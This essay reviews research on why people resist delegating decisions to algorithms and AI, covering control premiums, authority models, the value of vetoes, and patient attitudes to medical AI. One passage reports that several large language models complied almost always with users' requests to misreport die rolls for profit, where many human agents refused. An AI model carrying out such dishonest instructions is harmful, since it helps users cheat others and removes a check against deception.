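Logg and colleagues suggest that earlier findings of algorithm aversion may partly reflect people's excessive regard for their own opinions. In the airline-passenger task, people chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another participant's, although the algorithm was the same and their confidence in it hardly changed.

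In the experiments with business students, too, participants were more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whose forecasts an algorithm could replace. A manager may readily accept an algorithm in place of a subordinate's forecasts but reject it in place of the manager's own.

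Ownership can't be the whole explanation either. Participants choosing between the model and a stranger had no forecast of their own to defend, yet seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it. The effect was smaller than when participants' own forecasts were the alternative (coefficients of 0.23 and 0.38, respectively), though different people took part in the two experiments.

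### More serious decisions

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose the more reliable option when lives were at stake. The researchers had expected the opposite. They had 143 students in Germany imagine running a business that could provide a service using either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Success earned the student €4, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average.

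Each student saw one of six services, and the odds were the same for all six. Among students who had to provide driving, assess MRI scans or evaluate criminal case files, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% of those who had to arrange dates, select recipes or forecast the weather. Each additional point of perceived seriousness, on a scale from 0 to 10, lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3).

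Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people refuse the better option where failure would do the most harm. That description assumes students believed the odds. Drawing the result from a visible pack of cards made the payment credible, but someone who thinks a self-driving car is less safe than a human driver may find it hard to reason as if it were safer. Students also chose algorithms somewhat more often for tasks that computers already commonly do, such as weather forecasting.

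The services differed in more than seriousness. Judging a criminal case, for example, raises moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. A cleaner experiment would vary the seriousness of one task, such as by comparing a scan for a minor injury with one for a life-threatening disease. Only about 24 students saw each service. The difference in stakes was also imaginary, since a failed diagnosis cost the student the same €4 as a bad recipe.

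Both options in this experiment had students delegate the service, so the result concerns the kind of delegate people want for serious work. It doesn't show whether seriousness also makes them keep more decisions for themselves. The experiment by Park and colleagues can't settle this either, because none of its tasks was as serious as reading a medical scan.

### What pooled studies add

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and seven coauthors combined more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, to see what separates aversion to AI from appreciation of it. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. Coders rated how capable AI would seem in that setting and how much the task called for attention to the individual.

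People tended to prefer AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need to be personalised. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples. If either condition was missing, people tended to prefer humans. The team also tested whether other factors affected preferences, including whether a study measured behaviour or attitudes and whether the AI was a physical robot or software.

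This account fits the forecasting experiments fairly well. Watching a model make mistakes makes it seem less capable. In the 2015 experiments, participants also thought people were better than the model at treating each business student individually, but they saw no such human advantage in ranking states. Seeing errors had a larger effect in the business student task. Personalisation could explain this difference, but the model's smaller lead in that task could explain it equally well.

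The ratings describe settings, and those in which AI seems capable may also be ones where little can go wrong, such as dating a painting. A comparison across studies can't easily separate perceived capability from low stakes. Preferring an AI to a human also doesn't show whether someone would let either of them act without approval.

Resistance may also have changed since the early experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues published theirs online in 2014, when few participants could have had much practice consulting AI. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis that compares resistance between types of AI and over time. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) draw on this meta-analysis and other recent research to question whether people have any default aversion to algorithms.

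### Trading the final say for better results

Schaap and colleagues tested the question in three experiments, each with about 210 people. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert, each of which could vary in the quality of its results and in whether it made the final decision or left that to the participant. In the investment scenario, an agent with authority would choose the investments, and the money would leave the participant's bank account automatically. An agent without authority would recommend investments and wait for approval.

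The first experiment used imaginary investments with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The second repeated the choice with £1 that participants actually received. The third concerned an imaginary dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

The table shows how many points the average rating moved toward an agent when that agent offered the final say or better results.

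| Experiment | Final say with the algorithm | Final say with the human | Better results from the algorithm | Better results from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imaginary | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Investing, paid | No significant effect | No significant effect | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| Dating, imaginary | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

People cared much more about having the final say in dating than in investing. They cared about it almost equally with human and algorithmic agents. If people withheld authority mainly because they distrusted machines, the final say should have mattered more with the algorithm. They seem more reluctant to let anyone else make certain decisions.

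The effect sizes depend on what Schaap and colleagues offered. A return of 21% instead of 3% is a very large improvement, and control might have seemed more important if the improvement had been smaller. It is therefore risky to conclude that investors in general value returns over control.

The paid experiment doesn't show that people stop valuing control once money is involved. Schaap and colleagues chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed one as small as the one in the imaginary version. Participants who gave up control also risked no more than £1, and might feel differently with a pension at stake.

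Logg and Schlund (2024), cited by Schaap and colleagues, attribute much of the conflict between findings of aversion and appreciation to the difference between hypothetical questions and real judgments. That may help explain why some questionnaires find more aversion than experiments do. It can't explain why people abandoned the business-school model after seeing its errors, because their own bonuses depended on that choice.

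Averaged over all the offers, participants showed no significant preference for either agent in the two investing experiments. In the dating experiment they slightly preferred the human, with an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale where higher scores favored the algorithm. That average rose to 5.55 when only the algorithm left the final say to the participant, and fell to 2.22 when only the human matchmaker did.

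## What people pay to keep the final decision

In the dating experiment, people valued the final say almost equally whether the matchmaker was a human or an algorithm. Much of the reluctance to let AI act may therefore be a general reluctance to let anyone else act. Economists have measured this reluctance in money, in experiments where the only possible delegate was another person.

### Betting on oneself or on a partner

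The control premium is the expected earnings a person gives up to keep control of a decision. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants stake their pay either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the decisions. If they had only wanted to maximise their expected earnings, given their own beliefs about who would succeed, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

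Overconfident people would also bet on themselves too often, so the experimenters needed to know what participants believed before offering them any bets. In the working paper of the same title (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), participants previewed 20 logic questions for 15 seconds each, ten from their own quiz and ten from their partner's. After each preview, they estimated the chance of a correct answer, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. They learned about the bets only after making these estimates. They then made ten choices, each between winning $20 if they later answered one of their own questions correctly and winning $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed the two estimates but not the questions, so participants had no new information about who was more likely to succeed.

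Suppose someone can win $20 by betting on either themselves or their partner, and they put their own chance of success at 50% and their partner's at 55%. The bet on themselves is worth $10 on average, and the bet on their partner is worth $11. Someone who bets on themselves gives up a dollar by their own estimates, even if the 50% was too optimistic. A dislike of risk can't explain the choice either, because the prize is the same in both bets.

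Of the 84 participants whose choices Owens and colleagues analysed individually, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed price for keeping or giving up control. By the stricter of two ways of estimating that price, most of them (45) paid nothing, 18 paid to keep control and 6 paid to give it up. The average price was 3.1 percentage points of winning probability, or $0.62 on a $20 prize. The looser method gave 6.0 points, or $1.19. Participants could expect about $8 from a bet, so these averages equal about 8% and 15% of a bet's expected value.

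Participants were also less willing to bet on themselves when it meant taking a much worse bet. When the two estimates differed by more than 20 points, almost everyone took the better bet. When the estimates were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, compared with the 53.8% that their beliefs implied.

Some participants may have favoured themselves because they knew little about their partner. To test this, the experimenters gave one group the partner's score on an earlier quiz, the share of previous participants who had solved the question, and the partner's own estimate. The average individual premium was no lower in this group, but the excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared across all the group's choices, partly because a few participants repeatedly bet on their partner at a cost to themselves.

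The overall effect also differs in size between the published paper and the working paper. In the working paper, participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, when their beliefs implied 56.3%. That difference is 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 in the published paper. The average premium per person is the same in both, so it seems the safer figure to apply to other settings.

A premium of 3 to 6 points would be enough to keep people from using a delegate only slightly better than they are. A user who chooses well 82% of the time by hand would have little interest in an AI agent that does so 84% of the time, even if the user believed both figures. But the quiz participants kept the whole task, and a user who keeps only a confirm button may value that control less.

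### Valuing the decision itself

A person may also want to decide because they expect to choose better than a delegate, or because the delegate would put their own interests first. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tests whether deciding has value beyond these practical benefits.

One participant, the principal, could keep control of a project or hand it to another participant, the agent. Whoever had control chose a version of the project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over control. Control passed only if the agent's actual effort reached that minimum, so the principal didn't have to guess how hard the agent would work.

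At that level, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and delegating, and each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Bartling and colleagues later presented the two gambles as lotteries, with no decision to keep or give away, and measured the guaranteed sum that each was worth to the same person. If someone valued the gamble from delegating at 115 and the gamble from keeping control at 100, they had required an extra 15 to delegate. The lotteries already include all the money at stake, so the 15 is what making the decision was worth to them. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

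*Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on "preferences for authorship", links these results to people's refusal to use superior algorithms unless they can adjust the forecasts slightly. On this account, people want to contribute to the outcome, and it matters little whether a person or a program would otherwise decide.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

A user who approves everything an assistant recommends still has the right to decide but rarely decides anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, an agent looks for projects and proposes one to a principal, such as an employer. A principal who has studied the options picks their own favourite, but one who hasn't does best to approve the proposal, because a project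 picked blindly would probably be worse. In that case, the agent has real authority without formal authority.

The model shows how much the right to decide is worth to the principal. Let B be the value to the principal of their favourite project, and let α (between 0 and 1) be the share of that value they get, on average, from the agent's favourite. The principal knows the options with probability E and the agent knows them with probability e. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the principal can expect

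with formal authority: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

without it: e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

The second line includes cases where only the principal knows the options and the agent adopts their suggestion. If both sides know as much as before, the difference is

value of formal authority = E × e × (1 − α) × B

Formal authority matters only when both sides know the options and prefer different ones. Suppose the best flight is worth $200 to a traveller, and the assistant's favourite is worth $180 on average. The assistant knows the flights 95% of the time. If the traveller studies the alternatives on one trip in ten, the right to decide is worth 0.1 × 0.95 × $20, or $1.90 a trip. It is worth nothing to a traveller who never studies them, and $19 a trip, minus the value of the time spent, to one who always does.

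In this model, real authority moves to the agent when the employer is overloaded or a decision is urgent. An employer with too many matters to approve can't study each one and ends up endorsing poor projects. The same could happen to someone whose assistant asks for permission forty times a day. Each extra request leaves less attention for the others, so requiring approval for everything can reduce the user's real control.

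Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that delegation encourages initiative, since an employee who expects the boss to overrule them has less reason to look for good projects. This applies less well to software, because an AI assistant doesn't search fewer flights after its user overrules it.

The model also covers an arrangement between approval and full delegation, in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the improvement is worth more than that cost. If an assistant books a flight that the traveller can cancel for $30, the traveller will keep a flight that is $20 worse than the best one but cancel one that is $100 worse. The traveller loses a little on small disagreements but doesn't have to spend attention approving every booking, though this works only for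 actions that someone can undo.

### When asking for advice costs more than delegating

People who nearly always follow an adviser can still lose something by keeping the final decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed how this happens when the adviser knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with their own uncertainty. According to Foerster and Habermacher's summary, this is because delegation avoids the loss of information that communication involves.

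Suppose a traveller needs a hotel, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200. The assistant has information on the exact amount but is always biased towards spending $10 more. If the assistant books, the traveller overspends by $10.

If the assistant only gives advice, a traveller who knows about the bias will subtract $10. An assistant that foresees this will add another $10, the traveller will subtract that too, and soon neither can rely on exact figures, so only vague advice stays credible. With these numbers, the assistant can credibly report whether the right amount is below or above $130. The traveller then spends the middle of the reported range, $115 or $165. When the right amount is exactly $130, the assistant would like the traveller to spend $140, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport.

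The traveller now misses the right amount by about $18 (the square root of the average squared error), compared with $10 under delegation. Without advice, they would spend $150 and miss by about $29. Delegation is therefore better for any bias below $29. Once the bias reaches $25, even vague advice is worthless.

In this model, a modest bias towards expensive hotels is therefore a reason to let the assistant book, because withholding authority leaves the bias in place and makes the advice less informative. But this holds only if the assistant tailors its advice to how the traveller will react. If it gives its honest best estimate, no information is lost, and a traveller who follows the estimate gets the same hotel as under delegation with one extra tap. Travellers can also check some of what an assistant reports, such as the room rate, whereas the model assumes they can't.

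Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who needs approval has reason to propose what the principal will accept, even if something else would be better for both.

The answers differ in later models, which change what the agent can do. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that a veto is better than delegating if low-quality projects are likely enough and the veto deters the agent from ones they would otherwise carry out. This holds however far apart the two sides' preferences are. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to learn. An expert with authority learns only which action suits them best, while one who has to persuade somebody else may collect information that is equally useful to both.

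A veto over an AI assistant therefore seems most valuable when the assistant might otherwise attempt things that no user would approve. These models are less useful when the assistant's goals match the user's but it is mistaken.

### What a veto is worth against honest mistakes

Suppose an AI chooses the right action with probability q, and each wrong action costs L. Reviewing a proposed action costs c in time and attention and catches a share d of the errors. Without review, the expected loss per action is (1 − q)L. With review, it is the cost of looking plus the loss from errors that slip through, or c + (1 − q)(1 − d)L. If the reviewer never blocks a good action, review pays when

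(1 − q)dL > c

Suppose a $200 booking is worthless if wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each review costs $0.50, about a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour. If the AI is right 98% of the time, review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $200 = $3.20 per booking, well above its cost. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, review prevents an expected loss of only $0.16, so it costs $0.34 more than it saves. Review breaks even when the AI gets one booking in 320 wrong.

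The table keeps the same reviewer and the same $0.50 cost but changes the loss from an error.

| Loss from one error | Loss prevented per review, AI right 98% of the time | Loss prevented per review, AI right 99.9% of the time | Review pays if errors are more frequent than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.32 | $0.02 | 1 in 32 |
| $200 | $3.20 | $0.16 | 1 in 320 |
| $2,000 | $32.00 | $1.60 | 1 in 3,200 |
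| $20,000 | $320.00 | $16.00 | 1 in 32,000 |

An assistant can therefore be reliable enough to buy groceries without approval, but not a car. Rearranging the formula gives a spending limit. With a 98% reliable assistant, review is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $31. With a 99.9% reliable one, the threshold is $625. This assumes that the assistant is equally likely to make a mistake on large and small actions. If it makes more mistakes on unusual, expensive purchases, the limit should be lower.

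Reviewers also block actions that were fine. If they stop a share f of good actions and each unnecessary stop costs K, review pays when

(1 − q)dL > c + qfK

For instance, a traveller might reject a good flight, search again and pay $60 more. Suppose this happens with 5% of good bookings. Among 1,000 bookings by the 98% reliable assistant, the traveller catches 16 of the 20 errors and saves $3,200. They also reject 49 of the 980 good bookings, which costs $2,940, and spend time worth $500 on reviewing. The veto would clearly be worthwhile without the mistaken rejections, but with them it loses $240. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more good actions to block by mistake, so unnecessary stops make up a growing share of all stops.

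The share of errors caught is the least certain number here. A person who has approved hundreds of correct bookings may check the next one less closely, as some programmers do with coding agents. At 98% reliability and a $200 loss per error, review costs more than it saves if the user catches fewer than one error in eight. Such a user also has little real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But a screen that highlights an unusual date or price might raise d and lower c.

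The formula also leaves out any wish to decide for its own sake. With the 99.9% reliable assistant, someone would keep the confirm button on a $200 booking if they valued the final say at more than $0.34. The average quiz participant gave up $0.62 to $1.19 per bet, so a preference of that size would be enough. The amounts are only loosely comparable, since quiz participants kept the whole task and made just ten choices. Paying $0.34 to control a flight booking twice a year is a small expense, but at a hundred approvals a day the same preference would cost $34 a day.

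### People who would rather delegate to a machine

If people dislike giving up control to anyone, they might still prefer giving it to a machine over a person. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) builds on earlier findings that people delegate too little to other people. In its studies, people preferred to delegate decisions to AI over human agents, especially when the decisions involved losses. Explaining how the delegate reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to humans but not to AI.

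Candrian and Scherer connect this with research on social risk, the risk of depending on another person's choices. A human delegate might be careless or selfish with somebody else's money. People may worry less about such motives in a machine, even one that makes as many mistakes. Distrust of other people would then lead them to pay a higher premium to keep control when the delegate is a human than when it is a machine.

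Other experiments find no strong preference either way. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, summarises one by Germann and Merkle (2023), in which participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as financial intermediary and mainly looked at the returns. This result resembles those of the investing experiments by Schaap and colleagues. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), whom Antoniou also cites, found that information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, although they still used it too little. This suggests that part of the resistance comes from not knowing how good the algorithm is.

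Antoniou's model separates two reasons for turning down an algorithm. People may believe it is less able than a person, or they may dislike using it even when they think it equally able. Better evidence of quality should remove only the first kind of resistance. In the experiment, participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, after learning that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. They didn't systematically favour the economists, so there was no aversion to explain. However, the participants only assessed answers and didn't hand over any decisions.

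An experiment can show whether people hand over more authority to machines, rather than just prefer them as delegates, only if participants can keep the decision themselves.

### Handing over responsibility along with the decision

In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants chose between two real donations. The preselected one was $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, and the other was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate, and the delegate was another participant for some and an AI for others. The researchers carried out one donation in ten, and those who delegated never learned which donation their delegate had chosen.

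Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI, whether they were deciding who would receive a donation or which donation to destroy. Surveys about hypothetical dilemmas usually find that people want humans to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech argue that people's preferences change when they have to make the decision themselves, because delegating then relieves them of responsibility.

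In this setting, the right to decide seems to have been a burden for many people. They had nothing to gain personally, both options would help children, and choosing one meant withholding the other. The control premium can evidently be negative, as it was for six of the quiz participants. The comparison between delegates is limited because the human delegate was a stranger with no known expertise. Participants might have responded differently to a doctor or an aid worker.

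Delegation can also make it easier to behave badly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Nobody else saw the rolls. In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported ten rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report for them.

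| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Writing a rule requires a person to state that a 2 should become a 6, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave that to the machine and may not feel that they have lied. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to these methods, so the differences don't simply reflect dishonest people choosing the vaguest method.

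In a second experiment with 801 people, those with access to a machine could also report the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method let them cheat without spelling it out. About half delegated whichever method they had, although the chance to cheat discreetly changed what they asked the machine to do. But at most 60 cents were at stake, and a larger reward might have led more people to delegate.

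Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. Many human agents refused a request for full cheating, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2023 and 2024, complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions. Human agents therefore provide a check that users may not have asked for, and users who hand a task to a compliant machine also give up that check.

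It is less clear whether people escape blame by delegating to a machine. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which observers punished people less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine instead of a human, and another in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. A manager therefore has a reason to hand a layoff decision to software if they expect less punishment, or to keep it if they expect less reward.

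Hüholt and Szech also asked participants to rate how capable AI was of making moral decisions. Ratings were higher when participants could delegate to the AI, particularly when the donation was real. Participants seem to have adjusted their opinion of the AI to justify handing over the choice. This makes it harder to interpret surveys such as the one by Wheeler and colleagues, where trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted AI to do. Some respondents may have come to trust AI because they wanted to be rid of a task, rather than the other way round.

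## Patients who consult AI and want a doctor to decide

Many participants in the donation experiment were glad to leave a moral choice to a machine. Patients seem less willing to let AI make decisions about their own care, although a large share already ask it for advice.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of American adults, or about two-thirds of all chatbot users, use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. In Pew's detailed results, half of chatbot users ask what is causing their symptoms, 44% look for information about treatments, and 29% want help deciding whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found in June that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

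In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said they had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of AI advice. These users took advice from AI instead of a provider, but they still made the decision themselves.

A poll by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) comes closest to covering both roles. Only 42% of adults were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had reportedly used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. The 51% probably refers to AI users rather than all adults, because Pew found only 34% using chatbots for any health reason. The 42% is also hard to interpret, because "part of their care" covers everything from software that takes notes to software that prescribes.

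Neither Pew nor Ohio State reported how many people would accept a diagnosis or a prescription with no clinician involved. Pew asked whether a provider should tell patients when AI is used, and 81% said yes for making a diagnosis and 64% for ordering refills. People can want to know about something without objecting to it, so these figures don't measure refusal, and experiments are more useful for that purpose.

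### The fear of being treated as an average case

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared people's willingness to use human and automated providers for the same care, ranging from stress assessment to heart surgery. Participants were less likely to use the automated provider when the two performed equally well, and they would pay more to switch from a machine to a human than from a human to a machine.

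In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose among three providers who differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. An automated provider lowered an option's appeal by 29.78 points on average, but preferences varied widely (standard deviation 52.23). If individual scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the automated provider.

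Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual than others. It disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised or when participants were considering care for somebody else.

That last result is the most informative, because people who simply thought machines were bad at medicine should have objected on other people's behalf too. It also differs from the result of Park and colleagues' experiment, where people were about equally unwilling to let an AI act in their own relationships and in matters affecting strangers. Patients may see their bodies as more unusual than their friendships, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be confident of this.

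Resistance also disappeared when AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Compared with a machine acting alone, this arrangement gives a human the final say and gives the patient two opinions instead of one. Either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't directly measure the gap between accepting AI's advice and letting it decide. An experiment could separate the two by adding a condition in which a doctor advises and the machine decides. If patients accepted that arrangement just as readily, they would care more about having a human involved than about who holds authority.

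Patients may also be comparing AI with an idealized view of doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem like a black box, while they overestimate how well they understand the way doctors reach decisions.

### Do patients prefer a more accurate machine?

In three of their experiments, Longoni and colleagues told participants exactly how well each provider had performed. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, either another human or a computer. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured Y. The table gives the average answers when Y was a computer that performed better than the human.

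| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected to the conclusion that people resist medical AI even when it performs better. They calculated that all six averages were reliably above the midpoint of 4, and pointed out that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether provider Y was a human or a computer.

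Longoni and colleagues had instead compared the preference for a better computer with the preference for a better human. The better human received more support, so participants gave a computer less credit for the same advantage. Pezzo and Beckstead accept that finding but say it applies to a different question, since a patient choosing between a mediocre doctor and an excellent machine isn't being offered an excellent doctor.

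In their reply to Pezzo and Beckstead, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues say they never claimed that people always reject AI. Patients weigh the type of provider against accuracy and price, and a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh their dislike of a machine. Longoni and colleagues also correct Pezzo and Beckstead's account of the experiment with three providers, in which participants did see complete accuracy figures for all three.

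The two sides end up agreeing about the data. Pezzo and Beckstead make the stronger case about what patients would choose, and Longoni and colleagues are right that a machine starts at a disadvantage. How much this matters for deployment depends on whether patients ever see the error rates of doctors and machines side by side. Someone with a suspicious mole rarely sees that comparison for a dermatologist and a computer.

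### When the decision could kill someone

The side-by-side comparison matters a great deal in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a set of nine studies by Bigman and Gray (2018). Several of them used the story of Jason, a child who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate.

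Participants rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Jason died, the doctor averaged 2.81 and the computer 1.91. When he recovered fully, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. The doctor and the computer made the same choice with the same result in each version, so a worse outcome doesn't explain the computer's lower ratings. Bigman and Gray found similar differences for parole decisions, drone strikes and life-and-death driving decisions.

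The researchers argue that people think moral decisions require a mind that can both reason and feel. Participants rated the machines far lower on both abilities, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. This does not establish that the perceived lack of these abilities causes the aversion. When the researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it claim emotions, participants rated it as somewhat more able to feel but did not find its authority significantly more acceptable.

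In another study, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation:

- 4 chose HealthComp.
- 32 chose the doctor alone.
- 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp.

Two-thirds of participants therefore wanted the machine involved, but hardly any wanted it to decide. However, participants had no information about how well the doctor or the machine performed, and Bigman and Gray treat the study as relatively inconclusive. The study also doesn't explain why almost a third refused even a recommendation that the doctor could ignore.

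The 4% can rise when the computer outperforms the doctor. In a further experiment, participants had to choose between the two. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high.

The advantage almost vanished when separate groups each rated a single decider. All participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Some also read that their decider succeeded 95% of the time, but this made no significant difference. An expert computer received a mean rating of 2.63 and an average doctor 2.94, a difference in the doctor's favour that just missed statistical significance. Patients may therefore accept a superior machine when they have to choose between it and a doctor, but not be much impressed by its success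 rate alone.

These studies used only online workers in the US and Canada and only stories about life and death. Bigman and Gray did not test whether the aversion was specific to moral decisions. Most medical decisions that companies now want to automate are much less dramatic than Jason's operation.

### Is a supervising doctor enough?

Ana Bracic and colleagues measured the effect of a clinician's presence in a national experiment with 3,000 American adults. As Wadley describes in *The algorithm will see you now?*, they showed each participant 12 imaginary medical visits in pairs. The visits all involved AI but differed in six features, including how accurate the AI was, who had approved it and whether a clinician was present.

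In a December 2024 survey that used hypothetical choices, a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. AI that performed at or above specialist level made them up to 32.5% more likely. On these figures, many people would choose an excellent AI without a clinician over a mediocre one with a clinician, if those were the only options.

Other evidence suggests that human supervision doesn't remove all resistance to AI advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave participants identical medical advice but varied its stated source. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was attributed to AI, even AI under human supervision, than when it was attributed to a physician alone.

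This seems to contradict the finding that resistance disappears when AI supports a doctor. One possible explanation is that the doctors' roles differed. A doctor who consults software and then decides is still making the decision, whereas a doctor who supervises software may only be checking its output. If patients care about that distinction, a physician who approves an AI's output will reassure them less than one who uses the AI before reaching a view, even though the first arrangement may save hospitals more time.

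The label on medical advice seems to matter more to patients than the quality of the writing. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing its source. They rated AI answers as more trustworthy and satisfying than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. Patients who rely on their own impression of a chatbot's answer may therefore trust it too much and trust an approved and tested medical device too little.

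### Who is in a position to refuse

Patients' reluctance can slow the adoption of a chatbot or an app, because they choose whether to use it. It has less effect inside a clinic, where somebody else usually chooses the software. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 53% of adults think they have little or no say over whether their provider uses AI, and 63% would like more say. Only 16% knew that a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure.

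Patients can't refuse software if they don't know it is reading their scans. Three other groups can stop a medical AI even if every patient would accept it. Clinicians can decline to use it or press for its withdrawal. Insurers can decline to pay for it, or pay too little to cover a clinic's costs. Regulators can refuse permission, or require a doctor's approval that removes most of the savings. These obstacles have had different effects on two systems that hold real authority.

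### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and screening can find the damage before a patient notices vision loss. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, as the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months.

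The device's authority is narrow. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. In the trial before its authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

If a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, then at those rates the device will detect 87 cases and miss 13. It will also refer 84 healthy patients, but a specialist will examine everyone referred and soon correct those mistakes. Nobody reviews the 829 negative results until the next test, so the device has most of its authority in those cases.

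Patients may be least comfortable with AI when it tells them they don't need medical care. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI when it gave that advice. However, a patient who doubts the result of an AI eye screening can still book an appointment with a specialist.

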